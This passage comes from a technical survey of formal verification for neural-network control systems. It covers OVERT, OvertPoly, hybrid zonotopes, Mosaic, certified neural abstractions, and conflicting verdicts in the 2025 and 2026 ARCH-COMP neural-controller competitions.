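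The cart result is narrower than the competition requirement. It covers 1.5 seconds instead of 20, restricts only the position, and applies to a smaller controller, which has three layers of 25 nodes and was trained to imitate the original. For the original controller, with layers of 100 nodes, OVERT took more than 18 hours to compute the reachable sets over the same 1.5 seconds, but less than nine minutes to answer the direct query.

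NNV probably ran out of time on the cart because of the controller's ReLUs. When a ReLU's input can be positive or negative, NNV may have to split the set in two and track both pieces. By step 8 it was tracking nearly two million pieces.

On the pendulum, NNV had a different problem. For the first 20 steps, its sets were up to three or four orders of magnitude wider than OVERT's. Sets that wide can't prove much, but they are valid as long as they contain all the true states. By steps 21 to 25, the sets had grown to around 10⁶ in size, and Sidrane and colleagues observed that they no longer contained the true states, which were still close to upright and at rest. At steps 24 and 25, the sets had collapsed into lines. Sidrane and colleagues think numerical errors were the likely cause.

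NNV did not prove the property, so no wrong verdict followed. But a set that no longer contains the true states can miss the unsafe region by accident, and a tool that checks only whether the two overlap would then report the system as safe. The method would have produced a false proof, or at best an unsupported one, even though its mathematics is correct and its environment model contains no trained network. OVERT's gap and its use of proved ceilings guard against some such errors, but the gap protects only the bounds on the non-linear terms, not the arithmetic in the controller's constraints.

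Simulation is an easy way to check for such failures. Sidrane and colleagues plotted OVERT's pendulum sets with the region covered by a million simulated runs. A simulated state outside the computed set would show that the set is wrong, but finding none would not prove it correct.

### How OvertPoly bounds a product directly

OVERT uses logarithms so that it only has to approximate functions of one variable, but it then needs three approximations to bound a product. In *Polyhedral Enclosures*, Akinwande and colleagues, who include two of OVERT's developers, describe OvertPoly, a tool that bounds the product directly.

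For the car's term x₄ cos x₃, OvertPoly lays a grid over the possible speeds and headings and stores a lower and an upper value at every grid point. It cuts each grid cell into triangles. Over each triangle, the three lower values define a plane below the term's graph, and the three upper values define a plane above it. The regions between these planes form a polyhedral enclosure that contains the graph.

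OvertPoly calculates the values at the grid points from bounds on the two factors. If the speed in one cell lies between 1.5 and 1.6 and the cosine between 0.8 and 0.9, multiplying the extremes shows that the product lies between 1.2 and 1.44 everywhere in the cell. A grid point can be a corner of up to four cells, so OvertPoly assigns it the lowest of their lower values and the highest of their upper values. This keeps every lower bound below the surface and every upper bound above it.

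The range from 1.2 to 1.44 is wide because it ignores where in the cell the car is. OvertPoly can tighten it with the four McCormick inequalities. One is xy ≥ mx + ly − lm, where l and m are the lower limits of x and y, and the other three follow in the same way from the other corners of the cell. In the middle of the cell, where the speed is 1.55 and the cosine 0.85, the true product is 1.3175. The inequalities bound it between 1.315 and 1.320, a range 48 times narrower. When Akinwande and colleagues tested the car over five steps, the inequalities reduced the volume of the reachable set by 56% and raised the computing time from 19.8 to 23.8 seconds.

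The simplest MILP encoding uses one binary variable per triangle to record which triangle contains the current state. A more compact encoding numbers the triangles in binary, so the 98 triangles in the earlier estimate for the car's product would need only seven variables. With this encoding, the computing time fell from 520 to 354 seconds for the cart and from 1,949 to 1,634 seconds for the car.

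### OvertPoly against OVERTVerify and CORA

Akinwande and colleagues compared OvertPoly with OVERTVerify, the program that applies OVERT's bounds to closed loops, and with CORA, which passes curved sets through the controller and the environment without solving a MILP. They measured computing time and the volume of the last reachable set, where a smaller volume means a tighter over-approximation.

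| Problem | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 20 steps | 1.1 seconds, volume 0.0527 | 0.73 seconds, volume 0.0524 | 0.71 seconds, volume 1.84 |
| Car following another, 50 steps | 12.3 seconds, volume 0.0134 | 111 seconds, volume 0.0132 | 4.8 seconds, volume 684,160 |
| Cart, 20 steps | 562 seconds, volume 0.67 | 984 seconds, volume 0.64 | not verified, volume 603 |
| Unicycle car, 50 steps | 3,941 seconds, volume 0.000016 | 16,348 seconds, volume 0.00001 | crashed |

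On the three harder problems, OvertPoly was between 1.8 and 9 times as fast as OVERTVerify. Its sets were only 2% to 4% larger for the car-following problem and the cart, but about 60% larger for the unicycle, whose equations contain two products. CORA was fastest where it succeeded. CORA proved the car-following property despite computing an enormous set because the property depends on only some of the six variables.

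CORA's two failures apply to the discrete-time version and the settings used in this comparison. In the competitions, CORA proved the unicycle property for the differential equations in 2022 and the cart property in 2026. The cart problem here is also shorter than the competition's, covering only two seconds (20 steps of 0.1 seconds).

Most of the computing time seems to come from the controllers rather than from the bounds on the environment. When Akinwande and colleagues trained a new cart controller of the same size as the original, OvertPoly's time fell from 562 seconds to about two, although the cart's sine term had not changed. Sidrane and colleagues had similarly observed that, in OVERT, binary variables from the controller slowed the solver much more than those from the bounds. These results leave little reason to choose a trained approximator for speed, at least for equations this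 simple.

Larger equations are harder for both tools. Akinwande and colleagues also tested an aircraft whose orientation and rotation take six variables to describe, with up to 20 steps linked in one program. OVERTVerify exceeded a three-hour limit when it linked three steps, while OvertPoly stayed within the limit at 20. But at 20 steps OvertPoly's sets were several orders of magnitude larger than OVERTVerify's. OvertPoly would give a user an answer sooner, but that answer would more often be a spurious counterexample.

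### Hybrid zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope is another way to represent a set with flat sides. It uses linear equations over continuous and binary variables, and each setting of the binary variables selects one convex piece of the set. One hybrid zonotope can therefore represent a bent or disconnected set, including the exact input-output graph of a ReLU network.

Siefert, Bird and colleagues (2023), in *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition*, split equations into functions of one or two variables, much as OVERT does. They approximate each function with straight segments and add an interval that covers the largest possible error. In one example, they approximate the sine curve from −4 to 4 with 20 segments that join points on the curve. Each segment is 0.4 wide, so the standard error formula gives a maximum error of 0.4²/8 = 0.02. Adding ±0.02 to the segments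 produces a band that contains the true sine curve.

Their proof that this gives an over-approximation works for any approximation with a known error interval, so it would also apply to a trained sine network if someone had proved a bound on its error.

Siefert and colleagues avoid logarithms for products by writing xy as ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. This leaves two squares to bound, each a function of one variable, and works for negative numbers without rescaling. They also replace the Euler step for their pendulum with a more accurate rule, in which gravity and torque change the angle within the same step. A proof about this rule does not cover the differential equation without a bound on the remaining time-step error.

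Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems*, work backwards from the unsafe set, computing all the states that could lead into it within a given number of steps. If none of these are starting states, the system is safe for that many steps.

They also compare two kinds of band. One has the same error everywhere, as in Siefert and colleagues' method, and the other is built from OVERT's bounds. OVERT's band narrows near the points where its pieces meet, so it is usually tighter, but describing it takes more variables and equations. With 10 such points, the constant band needs 22 continuous variables and 14 equations, while OVERT's needs 36 and 20. Both also need nine binary variables. In a test on an oscillator with a cubic term, Zhang and colleagues obtained tighter sets with OVERT's bounds.

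### Removing spurious counterexamples with exact checks

All these methods can return spurious counterexamples. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents Mosaic, which eliminates them when the non-linear terms are polynomials.

Mosaic checks the network against rules instead of unrolling the loop. An earlier mathematical proof has shown these rules to be safe. They can be, for example, conditions under which a car may accelerate without hitting the one ahead. If the network's choices always obey the rules, the system is safe with no time limit, and the proof can cover the differential equations directly. The check has to handle polynomials, because the rules contain them.

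Mosaic first uses OVERT to replace the polynomials with linear bounds, then searches for violations with an ordinary network verifier. Each violation belongs to a region of inputs over which every ReLU stays on the same side of its kink, so the network reduces to a single linear formula there. Mosaic substitutes this formula into the original polynomial rules and uses an exact solver to check whether the region contains a real violation. The exact problem has only as many variables as the network has inputs, so it is far smaller than a problem that includes every ReLU. If the solver finds no violation, Mosaic discards the region and continues searching.

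Teuber and colleagues prove that this procedure is sound and complete for polynomial constraints on piecewise-linear networks. They applied it to eight aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each of which advises the pilot after a particular previous instruction. With the other aircraft in level flight, two networks were safe and six were not. One of the two safe networks, used after the instruction "do not climb", passed only because of the exact check, since the linear bounds alone had produced counterexamples that were all spurious.

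The largest networks in these experiments had 270 ReLUs. Mosaic requires an existing proof that the rules are safe, and its exact check does not cover sines. Teuber and colleagues leave non-polynomial constraints to future work.

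## Trained networks with a proved error bound: neural abstractions and certified approximations

OVERT and OvertPoly get valid proofs by doing without a trained network. Another option is to keep the network, prove a bound on its error and add that bound to the model. *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) introduced this approach for differential equations. Like VenMAS, it trains a ReLU network on samples of the dynamics, but a solver then checks the network against the original equations before the network is used in a safety proof.

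### A learner and a certifier

Their simplest benchmark is a water tank. Water flows in at a constant rate and drains faster as the level rises. If x is the level, then

ẋ = 1.5 − √x

The tank's level starts between 0 and 0.01 and must stay below 2 for two seconds. The square root is the only non-linear term.

A learner and a certifier run alternately. The learner samples levels from a chosen region, computes the true rate of change f(x) at each one, and trains a ReLU network N to minimise the average error. The certifier then searches the whole region for a point where f(x) and N(x) differ by more than a bound ε. It uses dReal, the general non-linear solver that Sidrane and colleagues had compared with OVERT. If dReal finds such a point, the learner adds it and some nearby points to the training data and continues training. If dReal proves that no such point exists, ε bounds the error throughout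 the region, including between the samples.

A network with two ReLUs is enough to show how this works:

N(x) = 1.441 − 2.121·max(0, x) + 1.591·max(0, x − 0.222)

Between 0 and 2, the network's graph is two straight pieces that meet at x = 0.222, and its error never exceeds 0.059. If the user asks for a bound of 0.06, the certifier accepts the network. If the user asks for 0.05, the certifier can return x = 0, where the true rate is 1.5 and the network's output is 1.441. More training will not help, because no function with two straight pieces can keep its error below 0.059 on this range. The user must then use a larger network or accept a looser bound. The loop may therefore never finish, so in practice it needs a time limit.

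### Why the bound makes the proof carry over

The error bound enters the model as a disturbance d:

ẋ = N(x) + d, with −ε ≤ d ≤ ε

The disturbance can take any value in this range and can change at any moment. Abate and colleagues call the resulting model a neural abstraction.

Their proof that the abstraction is an over-approximation shows that every trajectory of the original tank that stays in the region is also a trajectory of the abstraction. At each moment the tank's rate of change is f(x), which equals N(x) plus the difference f(x) − N(x). The certifier has proved that this difference is at most ε in size, so it is one of the values that d can take. A safety proof for the abstraction therefore carries over to every original trajectory that stays in the region. If the original model already has a disturbance, as the unicycle car does, ε has to cover that as well as the network's error.

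The same repair would work in VenMAS's format. VenMAS sets the variable v, which stands for the sine, equal to the network's output N(θ). With a proved error bound ε, the program would instead require N(θ) − ε ≤ v ≤ N(θ) + ε. Both inequalities are linear, so they add no binary variables, and the solver then computes how the error spreads through the closed loop. A proof about this model would also hold for the stepped pendulum, as OVERT's proofs do.

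Abate and colleagues did not test their method on such a loop. None of their benchmarks contains a neural controller, and their networks approximate the entire right-hand side of the equations instead of a single term.

### From a network to a hybrid automaton

To compute reachable sets, Abate and colleagues translate the network into a hybrid automaton, a model that switches between sets of equations, called modes, as the state moves from one region to another. As in Mosaic's exact check, fixing which ReLUs are on or off reduces the network to one linear formula. The states that produce a given on-off pattern form a region with flat sides, and each such region becomes a mode.

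The two-ReLU network for the tank gives two modes:

| Level | Equation in this mode |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.222 | ẋ = 1.441 − 2.121x + d |
| 0.222 to 2 | ẋ = 1.088 − 0.530x + d |

When the level reaches 0.222, the automaton switches from one equation to the other without changing the level. The automaton runs in continuous time, so this method needs no Euler steps. SpaceEx, an established tool for automata with linear equations, computes the reachable set.

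A network with H ReLUs has 2^H on-off patterns, but most correspond to no state. Abate and colleagues therefore consider one ReLU at a time and drop any combination that leaves an empty region. One of their networks with 22 ReLUs has about four million patterns, of which only 32 became modes. The number of modes matters because, as they note, tools of this kind rarely handle models with more than about a hundred modes.

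### Results on small models

Abate and colleagues compared their method with Flow\*, a tool that encloses the solutions of differential equations with polynomials and error intervals:

| Model | Variables | ReLUs per layer | Modes | Neural abstraction | Flow\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 2 | 10, 16 | 8 | safe, 215 seconds | safe, 1.3 seconds |
| Steam governor | 3 | 12 | 29 | safe, 219 seconds | safe, 62 seconds |
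| Exponential | 2 | 14, 14 | 12 | safe, 308 seconds | no result, 1,034 seconds |
| Water tank | 1 | 12 | 6 | safe, 49 seconds | cannot analyse |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 2 | 10 | 12 | safe, 19 seconds | cannot analyse |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 2 | 12, 10 | 32 | safe, 59 seconds | cannot analyse |

Flow\* was faster on the two ordinary models that both tools solved, by a factor of 165 for the jet engine. Neural abstractions have the advantage in the last three rows, where the equations contain roots such as √x. The slope of these roots is infinite at zero, which is a problem for Flow\* because it relies on derivatives. The certifier only compares values of f and N, so it still works where the slope is infinite.

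Such equations can have several solutions from the same starting point. In the model Non-Lipschitz 1, ẋ = y and ẏ = √x. A system that starts at x = 0 and y = 0 can stay there forever, but x = t⁴/144 also satisfies the equations. The abstraction covers both solutions, because the proof applies to every trajectory of the original model.

The certifier took most of the time on the harder models. For the jet engine, it took 194 of the 215 seconds, while SpaceEx needed less than two. In a separate test, Abate and colleagues ran the loop ten times per network and required an error of at most 0.5 within 300 seconds. Every run succeeded for the jet engine and the steam governor. Success on the exponential model depended on the network's size, with five successful runs for a network with ten ReLUs and nine for one with 20.

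*On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate, 2023) extended the method to models with four and six variables and to two other kinds of network. One has constant pieces instead of sloping ones, so it is crude but usually quick to analyse in low dimensions. The other uses smooth sigmoid units and was the most accurate but slow to analyse. On the Non-Lipschitz 2 model, the average error bounds, summed over both variables, were 1.97 for constant pieces, 0.12 for ReLU networks and 0.08 for sigmoid networks. The average total times were 33, 86 and 368 seconds, respectively.

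The experiments computed reachable sets over one second but did not check any safety property. They also started four runs at a time and kept the first to succeed, which makes the method look more reliable than a single run would. Even so, three of the ten repetitions on the six-variable model exceeded the 30-minute limit.

The difficulty is clearer in a test without parallel runs, where SpaceEx finished for only three of ten ReLU abstractions of Non-Lipschitz 2. Edwards and colleagues then gave each piece its own error bound, because a network is usually more accurate in some regions than in others. This lowered the average bound from 0.14 to 0.07 and raised successes to six, and certification took only about two seconds longer. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (2025) reports a similar benefit from location-dependent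 error bounds for abstractions that don't use neural networks.

Approximating every equation in the six-variable model also adds avoidable error. Five of the six equations are linear, and the sixth is ẋ₀ = 0.2 − √x₀. The trained network approximates all six, and its error bounds add up to 1.30. Keeping the linear equations and replacing only the square root with two well-chosen straight pieces would give an error of 0.042 in one equation and none in the others. For the original water tank, the trained networks had six to eight pieces and error bounds between 0.08 and 0.10, whereas six well-placed pieces can reach 0.0084. The loop stops once the certifier accepts a bound, so it does not search for the most accurate network of a given size.

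### Faster certification with local linear models

*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) replaces dReal, the slowest part of the loop. The method divides the region into boxes and encloses the original function in each box between two parallel linear functions. Marabou, a standard network verifier, then checks whether the network stays close enough to both linear functions, without processing the non-linear function itself.

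For example, between 1.0 and 1.2, the tangent to the sine at 1.1 is never below the sine and is at most 0.0045 above it. To certify an error of at most 0.006, it is enough to show that the network is at most 0.0015 above the tangent and at most 0.006 below it. If the network is 0.003 above the tangent somewhere, this check fails, although the network may be accurate enough. The method then computes the true error at that point. If the error exceeds 0.006, the point is a real counterexample. Otherwise, the method splits the interval in two and draws a new tangent in each half. The new tangents are at most 0.0011 above the sine, so the network can be up to 0.0049 above them and still pass.

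The boxes are independent of one another, so several processors can check them at once. The method also treats each output separately and at first splits only along the variables that make that output non-linear. The gains are largest for bigger networks. These results are for networks with three layers of 64 nodes:

| Model | Inputs | Certified error bound | New method | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
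| Water tank | 1 | 0.007 | 0.56 seconds | 459 seconds |
| Jet engine | 2 | 0.012 | 19 seconds | over 1 hour |
| Exponential | 2 | 0.04 | 3.9 seconds | over 1 hour |
| Steam governor | 3 | 0.06 | 69 seconds | over 1 hour |
| Spacecraft | 7 | not stated | 95 seconds | over 1 hour |

The spacecraft's seven inputs are five state variables and two control inputs, which is the form that a model for a closed loop needs.

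Mathiesen and colleagues certify only that the network is close to the original and report no safety proofs that use these networks. Such proofs could be difficult because 192 ReLUs may produce far more modes than SpaceEx can handle. A MILP-based verifier would need up to 192 binary variables per time step, compared with 24 for VenMAS's sine network.

The new method reports which boxes passed as well as counterexamples, while dReal returns only a single counterexample. In one test, a network predicted 50 future states of a simple two-variable system. Its mean squared error on validation data was only 0.002, but the method found two starting points, both near a corner of the region, from which some predictions were off by more than 0.1. It certified the other 99.03% of the region. VenMAS's approximators could have the same problem, since nobody reported a maximum error for them.

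Certifying large networks still takes a lot of computation. Mathiesen and colleagues also compared a network of 4.2 million parameters, trained on a chaotic three-variable system called the Lorenz attractor, with a compressed version of 67,000 parameters. Certifying an error bound of 0.6 between the two networks took 89 hours and 3.5 million boxes. A safety proof for the small network would therefore extend to the large one, but not to the Lorenz equations, because the bound does not cover either network's error relative to them.

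The linear bounds that Mathiesen and colleagues compute for each box already enclose the original function, so a verifier could use them directly, without the network. Two papers take a similar approach. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) computes linear lower and upper bounds on the dynamics in each cell with alpha-beta-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe. *S³* (2026) uses tangent models with a known error bound to find which cells a system can reach in one step. Certifying a network is worth the extra work only if the network describes the dynamics with far fewer pieces than the boxes would, or if several later proofs can reuse it.

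### When the bound turns "proved" into "unknown"

Adding an error bound also makes some true properties impossible to prove. Suppose the level in the water tank has to stay below 1.4, instead of 2, for two seconds. The level rises throughout, so only its final value matters. That value is highest when the level starts at 0.01, the highest possible start, and the disturbance stays at its maximum.

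With the two-ReLU network and no disturbance, the level reaches 0.222 after 0.18 seconds. It then follows the second equation and ends at 1.35, so a verifier that used only the network would report "proved". With the error bound included, the rate can be 0.059 higher at every moment, and the level can reach 1.43. The verifier then cannot exclude a violation, so it has to report "unknown".

| Model | Highest level after 2 seconds | Verdict for a limit of 1.4 |
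|---|---|---|
| Original equation | 1.30 | the property holds |
| Two pieces, no error bound | 1.35 | "proved", but unsupported |
| Two pieces, error bound 0.059 | 1.43 | unknown |
| Three pieces, error bound 0.03 | 1.36 | proved |

The original level stays below 1.4, so the first "proved" verdict was true but unsupported. The modelled rate can be up to 0.118 above the true one, twice the error bound, because the disturbance can add 0.059 where the network's output is already 0.059 too high. With a third straight piece, the smallest possible error falls to 0.03 and the proof succeeds.

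With a different network, the bound would prevent a false proof. Suppose a network has many pieces but its output is 0.059 too low everywhere, and the limit is 1.25. Without the bound, the modelled level ends at 1.23 and the verifier reports "proved", although the true level reaches 1.30. With the bound, the modelled level can also reach 1.30, and the verdict becomes "unknown". The "unknown" verdict alone does not distinguish these two situations.

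### Using one neural model to verify another

*Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2025) shows how much depends on the tightness of the bound. It compares two models built from the same network f. A neural ODE is the differential equation ẋ = f(x). A residual network, or ResNet, computes y = u + f(u), adding the network's output to its input once. The ResNet is therefore a single Euler step of length 1 for the neural ODE, and the gap between them is a time-step error.

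Sayed and colleagues bound this gap with Taylor's theorem. The error of the Euler step is half the acceleration at some moment during the step, and for a neural ODE the acceleration is f′(x)·f(x), where f′ is the matrix of f's derivatives. That moment is unknown, so they compute a set that contains every state the neural ODE can pass through and bound the expression over that set. The moment can differ between variables, but the box they draw around all the possible errors allows for this.

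The same formula applies to the TORA cart. Without its arm, the cart has an acceleration term equal to its distance from the origin. For a start in the middle of the allowed ranges, the formula bounds the error of a one-second Euler step at 0.46 in each variable. The actual errors are 0.20 in position and 0.40 in velocity.

Sayed and colleagues verify one model through the other by enlarging the analysed model's reachable set by the error set and checking whether the result lies inside the safe set. The algorithm can return only "safe" or "unknown". They tested it on a neural ODE with five variables, two of which had to end within given ranges. Their largest error bound for any variable was 0.064, which was small enough to prove each model safe through the other. An older formula, similar to the error-growth formula for the pendulum, multiplies the error by a growth factor and gives a bound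 of 0.64. With that bound, the enlarged sets extended well beyond the safe set, so neither proof succeeded.

In the simulations, some outputs of the neural ODE lay outside the reachable set computed for the ResNet, so a proof about the ResNet would not have covered them without the error bound. The bound is less useful for transferring a proof from the ResNet to the neural ODE than for the reverse, because computing the error set already requires a reachable set for the neural ODE over the whole step, and a verifier could often check safety on that set directly.

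### Staying inside the certified region

An error bound holds only over the region that the certifier searched. Abate and colleagues include this restriction in their definition of a trajectory, which must stay in the region throughout. Their theorem therefore doesn't rule out the real system leaving the region and later entering an unsafe state. A complete safety proof must also show that the system stays inside the region.

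The abstraction itself can often provide this second proof. In the tank example, the region runs from 0 to 2, and the level in the two-piece abstraction never exceeds 1.43 in two seconds. As long as the true level stays in the region, it follows a trajectory of the abstraction, so it is at most 1.43. Because the level changes continuously, it cannot get from there to 2 without passing through the values in between, so it cannot leave through the top in that time. It cannot leave through the bottom either, because an empty tank fills.

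In discrete time, the system can jump out of the region in a single step, so the verifier has to check every step. If all the modelled states at one step lie in the region, the bound applies to the next step, and the argument repeats. OVERT's boxes already provide this check. In VenMAS, the solver would have to check whether the angle can leave the sine network's certified range at any step.

The region is easy to specify wrongly. In the appendix to *Neural Abstractions*, every variable ranges from −1 to 1 unless a model's entry gives another range, and the water tank's entry gives none. This must be an oversight, because √x has no real value below zero and the unsafe levels start at 2. Edwards and colleagues later gave the range as 0 to 2. If the region ended at 1, the true water level would leave it after 1.3 seconds, and the theorem would not cover the rest of the two-second run.

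Reusing a certified network for another problem can cause the same mistake. Mathiesen and colleagues certified their water-tank network for levels from 0.1 to 10, but the tank in the original safety problem starts between 0 and 0.01. Its level takes up to 0.08 seconds to reach 0.1, and a proof would need a separate bound for that period. Similarly, the 99.03% result is for a partly certified network and can support a proof only for trajectories that avoid the uncertified boxes.

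Sometimes the original equations show that a system stays in a region. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers* (2026) concerns networks that estimate a system's hidden state from measurements. One of its test systems conserves energy, so a trajectory's energy never exceeds the highest starting energy. The set of states at or below that energy is bounded, and the certifier checks the networks over a box that contains the whole set, so the error bound holds for all time. This argument does not apply directly to the pendulum or the TORA cart, because a motor or a neural controller can add energy.

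### When nobody knows the original equations

The certifier compares the network with the original function, so it needs more information about that function than samples. This removes one attraction of trained approximators, which can be built from samples alone. Mathiesen and colleagues show that a proved limit on how fast the function changes is enough, but the resulting bounds are loose. If we knew only that the sine never changes faster than its argument, certifying an error of 0.006 between 0 and 1.2 would take more than 100 boxes. At the same resolution in each variable, a function of seven variables would need more than 100⁷ boxes, or a hundred trillion.

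Without such information, a verifier can prove properties only of the learned model. *Efficient Neural Hybrid System Learning and Transition System Abstraction for Dynamical Systems* (Yang, Mo and Xiang, 2024) divides a system's states into regions and fits a small network to the data from each. It merges two regions when a single network has a low enough mean squared error on both. It then uses the networks' reachable sets to decide which parts of the state space can follow which. This calculation includes no term for the networks' error, so it can miss a transition that the real system makes.

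Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, compute guaranteed reachable sets for learned robot models, fast enough to use while a robot plans its movements and in experiments with up to 72 dimensions. Their planning method represents sensing errors, modelling errors and outside disturbances together as a box of possible starting states. The reachable sets are valid for the learned model from every start in that box, but a modelling error recurs at every step. If the model misplaces an object by one millimetre per step, always in the same direction, the prediction can be 20 millimetres off after 20 steps, and a starting box that extends one millimetre to each side may not cover that error. Frequent replanning from new measurements limits the build-up, but a guarantee for the real robot would still need a proved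 bound on the error of each step.

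## The 2025 and 2026 competitions: tools that disagree because they verify different models

Even with an error bound on a non-linear term, a proof can still be wrong if the verifier changes another part of the closed loop. In the 2025 competition, four tools proved that the pendulum meets its requirement, and a fifth, immrax, reported that it does not. None of the five had replaced the sine with a trained network. The results differed because immrax analysed a controller that adjusts the torque continuously, while the others analysed one that adjusts it every 0.05 seconds.

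### The competition today

ARCH-COMP is the yearly competition of a workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems, and has had a category for neural controllers since 2019. The organisers do not rank the tools. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers five tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV. All except NNV returned in 2026. Both competitions used the same 12 problems, including the pendulum, the unicycle car, the TORA cart, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. The controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons.

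Differential equations define the environment in every problem except aircraft collision avoidance, which moves in one-second steps. As in the unicycle problem, the controller holds its output constant between readings (sample-and-hold). For tools that work in discrete time, the reports also define a version that uses Euler steps. The pendulum's discrete and continuous requirements now cover the same stretch of motion, unlike in 2020.

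No current entrant describes using a trained approximator for the environment. CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and CORA enclose the solutions of the original equations. CORA does this with curved sets called polynomial zonotopes, and NNV relies on CORA for non-linear environments. VenMAS has not entered since 2020.

immrax also works with the true equations. As its developers explain in *immrax* (2024), it turns the system into a larger one, called an embedding system, that tracks bounds on the state instead of the state itself. For example, if the pendulum's angle lies between 1.0 and 1.175, the gravity term 2 sin θ lies between 1.683 and 1.845, and these limits determine how fast the bounds on the velocity can move. One trajectory of the embedding system then encloses every trajectory of the original. For the pendulum, immrax used a newer version, described in *Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled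 Dynamical Embeddings* (2025), in which the enclosing set has flat sides that turn with the motion.

### Two verdicts on the pendulum

Between 2023 and 2025, the organisers reduced the pendulum's largest starting angle from 1.2 to 1.175. The angle must still lie between 0 and 1 from 0.5 to 1.0 seconds after the start.

| Tool | How the controller acts | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | torque held for 0.05 seconds | proved, 3.8 seconds | proved, 4.1 seconds |
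| CROWN-Reach | torque held for 0.05 seconds | proved, 0.63 seconds | proved, 0.65 seconds |
| JuliaReach | torque held for 0.05 seconds | proved, 11.1 seconds | proved, 4.1 seconds |
| NNV | torque held for 0.05 seconds | proved, 99.5 seconds | did not enter |
| immrax | torque changes continuously | violated, 0.005 seconds | violated, 0.028 seconds |

immrax supports only continuous feedback, in which the torque at every instant is the network's output for the state at that instant. Its developers said so in the competition report, and they supported their verdict with a simulation from the upper corner of the starting set, at angle 1.175 and velocity 0.2. In that simulation, the angle is still above 1 after half a second.

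The two verdicts are compatible because they concern different models. The four proofs apply to the pendulum that the benchmark describes, while immrax's violation applies to a pendulum with the same equation of motion and the same network, but with the two connected differently. Neither model over-approximates the other, so a proof or counterexample for one does not carry over to the other.

It may seem odd that the controller with more up-to-date information does worse. A simple controller, u = −0.5θ − 0.4ω, shows how this can happen. It is not the benchmark's network, but it also brings the pendulum to an angle of about 1 after half a second. From the upper corner, it starts with a torque of −0.67. As the pendulum begins to swing back, the velocity term weakens the torque, which under continuous feedback has fallen to about −0.61 after 0.05 seconds. The sampled controller keeps pushing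 at −0.67 for the whole interval. It reacts late in the following intervals too, so the pendulum gets further in the same time:

| Model with u = −0.5θ − 0.4ω | Angle after 0.5 seconds | At most 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Differential equation, torque held for 0.05 seconds | 0.994 | yes |
| Differential equation, continuous feedback | 1.008 | no |
| Euler steps of 0.05 seconds | 1.013 | no |

The angles differ by less than 0.02, but that is enough to change the verdict. The Euler model fails even though it updates its torque on the same schedule as the sampled model that passes. The competition's discrete and continuous requirements can therefore have opposite verdicts even when their time windows match.

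The relevant verdict for a physical pendulum depends on how often its controller updates. The four proofs apply if it updates every 0.05 seconds. A faster computer could update more often, which would bring the system closer to immrax's model. With the simple controller, updating every 0.01 seconds would leave the angle at about 1.005, violating a requirement that the same controller meets at 0.05 seconds.

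### An unclear verdict on attitude control

The second disagreement concerns a rotating rigid body, such as a satellite. Three variables describe its rotation and three describe its orientation, and a neural controller updates three torques every 0.1 seconds. The body must not enter an unsafe set within three seconds. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved in both years that it does not, and NNV reached no verdict in 2025.

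It is unclear what immrax concluded. Its results table marks the problem as violated, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues write in their closing discussion that immrax found counterexamples for both problems. But the immrax team writes that they were "able to verify the benchmark", and they don't describe a failing trajectory, as they do for the pendulum.

The problem statement may have contributed to the confusion. It first says that the system should not reach the unsafe set, then adds that the aim is to show that this specification "does not hold". Two teams could therefore record opposite verdicts from the same reachable set, depending on which sentence they took literally.

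The pendulum disagreement is therefore well documented, but the one on attitude control could be a real effect of continuous feedback or a labelling error. A few simulations under continuous feedback could probably settle this by showing whether the body enters the unsafe set, since the starting set is only 0.01 wide in each variable and the unsafe set is 0.1 to 0.2 wide. All six variables have to be inside their unsafe ranges at the same moment, so an overlap in immrax's plot, which shows only two of them, would not be enough to show that the body enters the unsafe set.

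Both disagreements recurred in 2026. Sasaki and colleagues again attribute them to continuous feedback, and their report repeats the conflicting statements about attitude control.

### Agreement can hide the same difference

immrax also proved four other results in each year: one for a car that follows another, one for a robot that steers around an obstacle, and two for the TORA cart with controllers that are not pure ReLU networks. Other tools proved the same four properties, so these results attracted no comment. But immrax's proofs still concern continuous feedback. The gap between the models may be larger for these two cart controllers than for the pendulum's, because they hold their output for half a second. If no other tool had analysed the cart, immrax's verdict on the benchmark would have been an unsupported proof.

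The computing times are not directly comparable either. In 2025, immrax took 0.02 seconds on one of the cart problems, JuliaReach 0.36 seconds and NNV 64 seconds, but immrax was solving a different problem from the other two.

VenMAS's 2020 proofs were unsupported for a similar reason, although VenMAS had changed the non-linear terms and the time steps, while immrax changed the controller's timing. The pendulum disagreement was easier to notice than a false proof would have been, because a "violated" verdict appeared alongside four proofs of the same requirement.

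The competition reports contain several other results in which a tick in the table stands for something other than a proof of the stated problem:

- GoTube, which took part in 2024, uses statistical verification. According to *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024), its verdicts hold with 90% confidence. One of its ticks for the docking spacecraft covers only the computation of trajectories and not the safety requirement.
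- CORA's tick for a pole balanced on a cart applies to a starting set with each side reduced to 40% of its length, which leaves less than 3% of the volume. An asterisk marks the result. JuliaReach also proved the quadrotor safe from a much smaller starting set, but recorded the result as "unknown" in 2025 and 2026.
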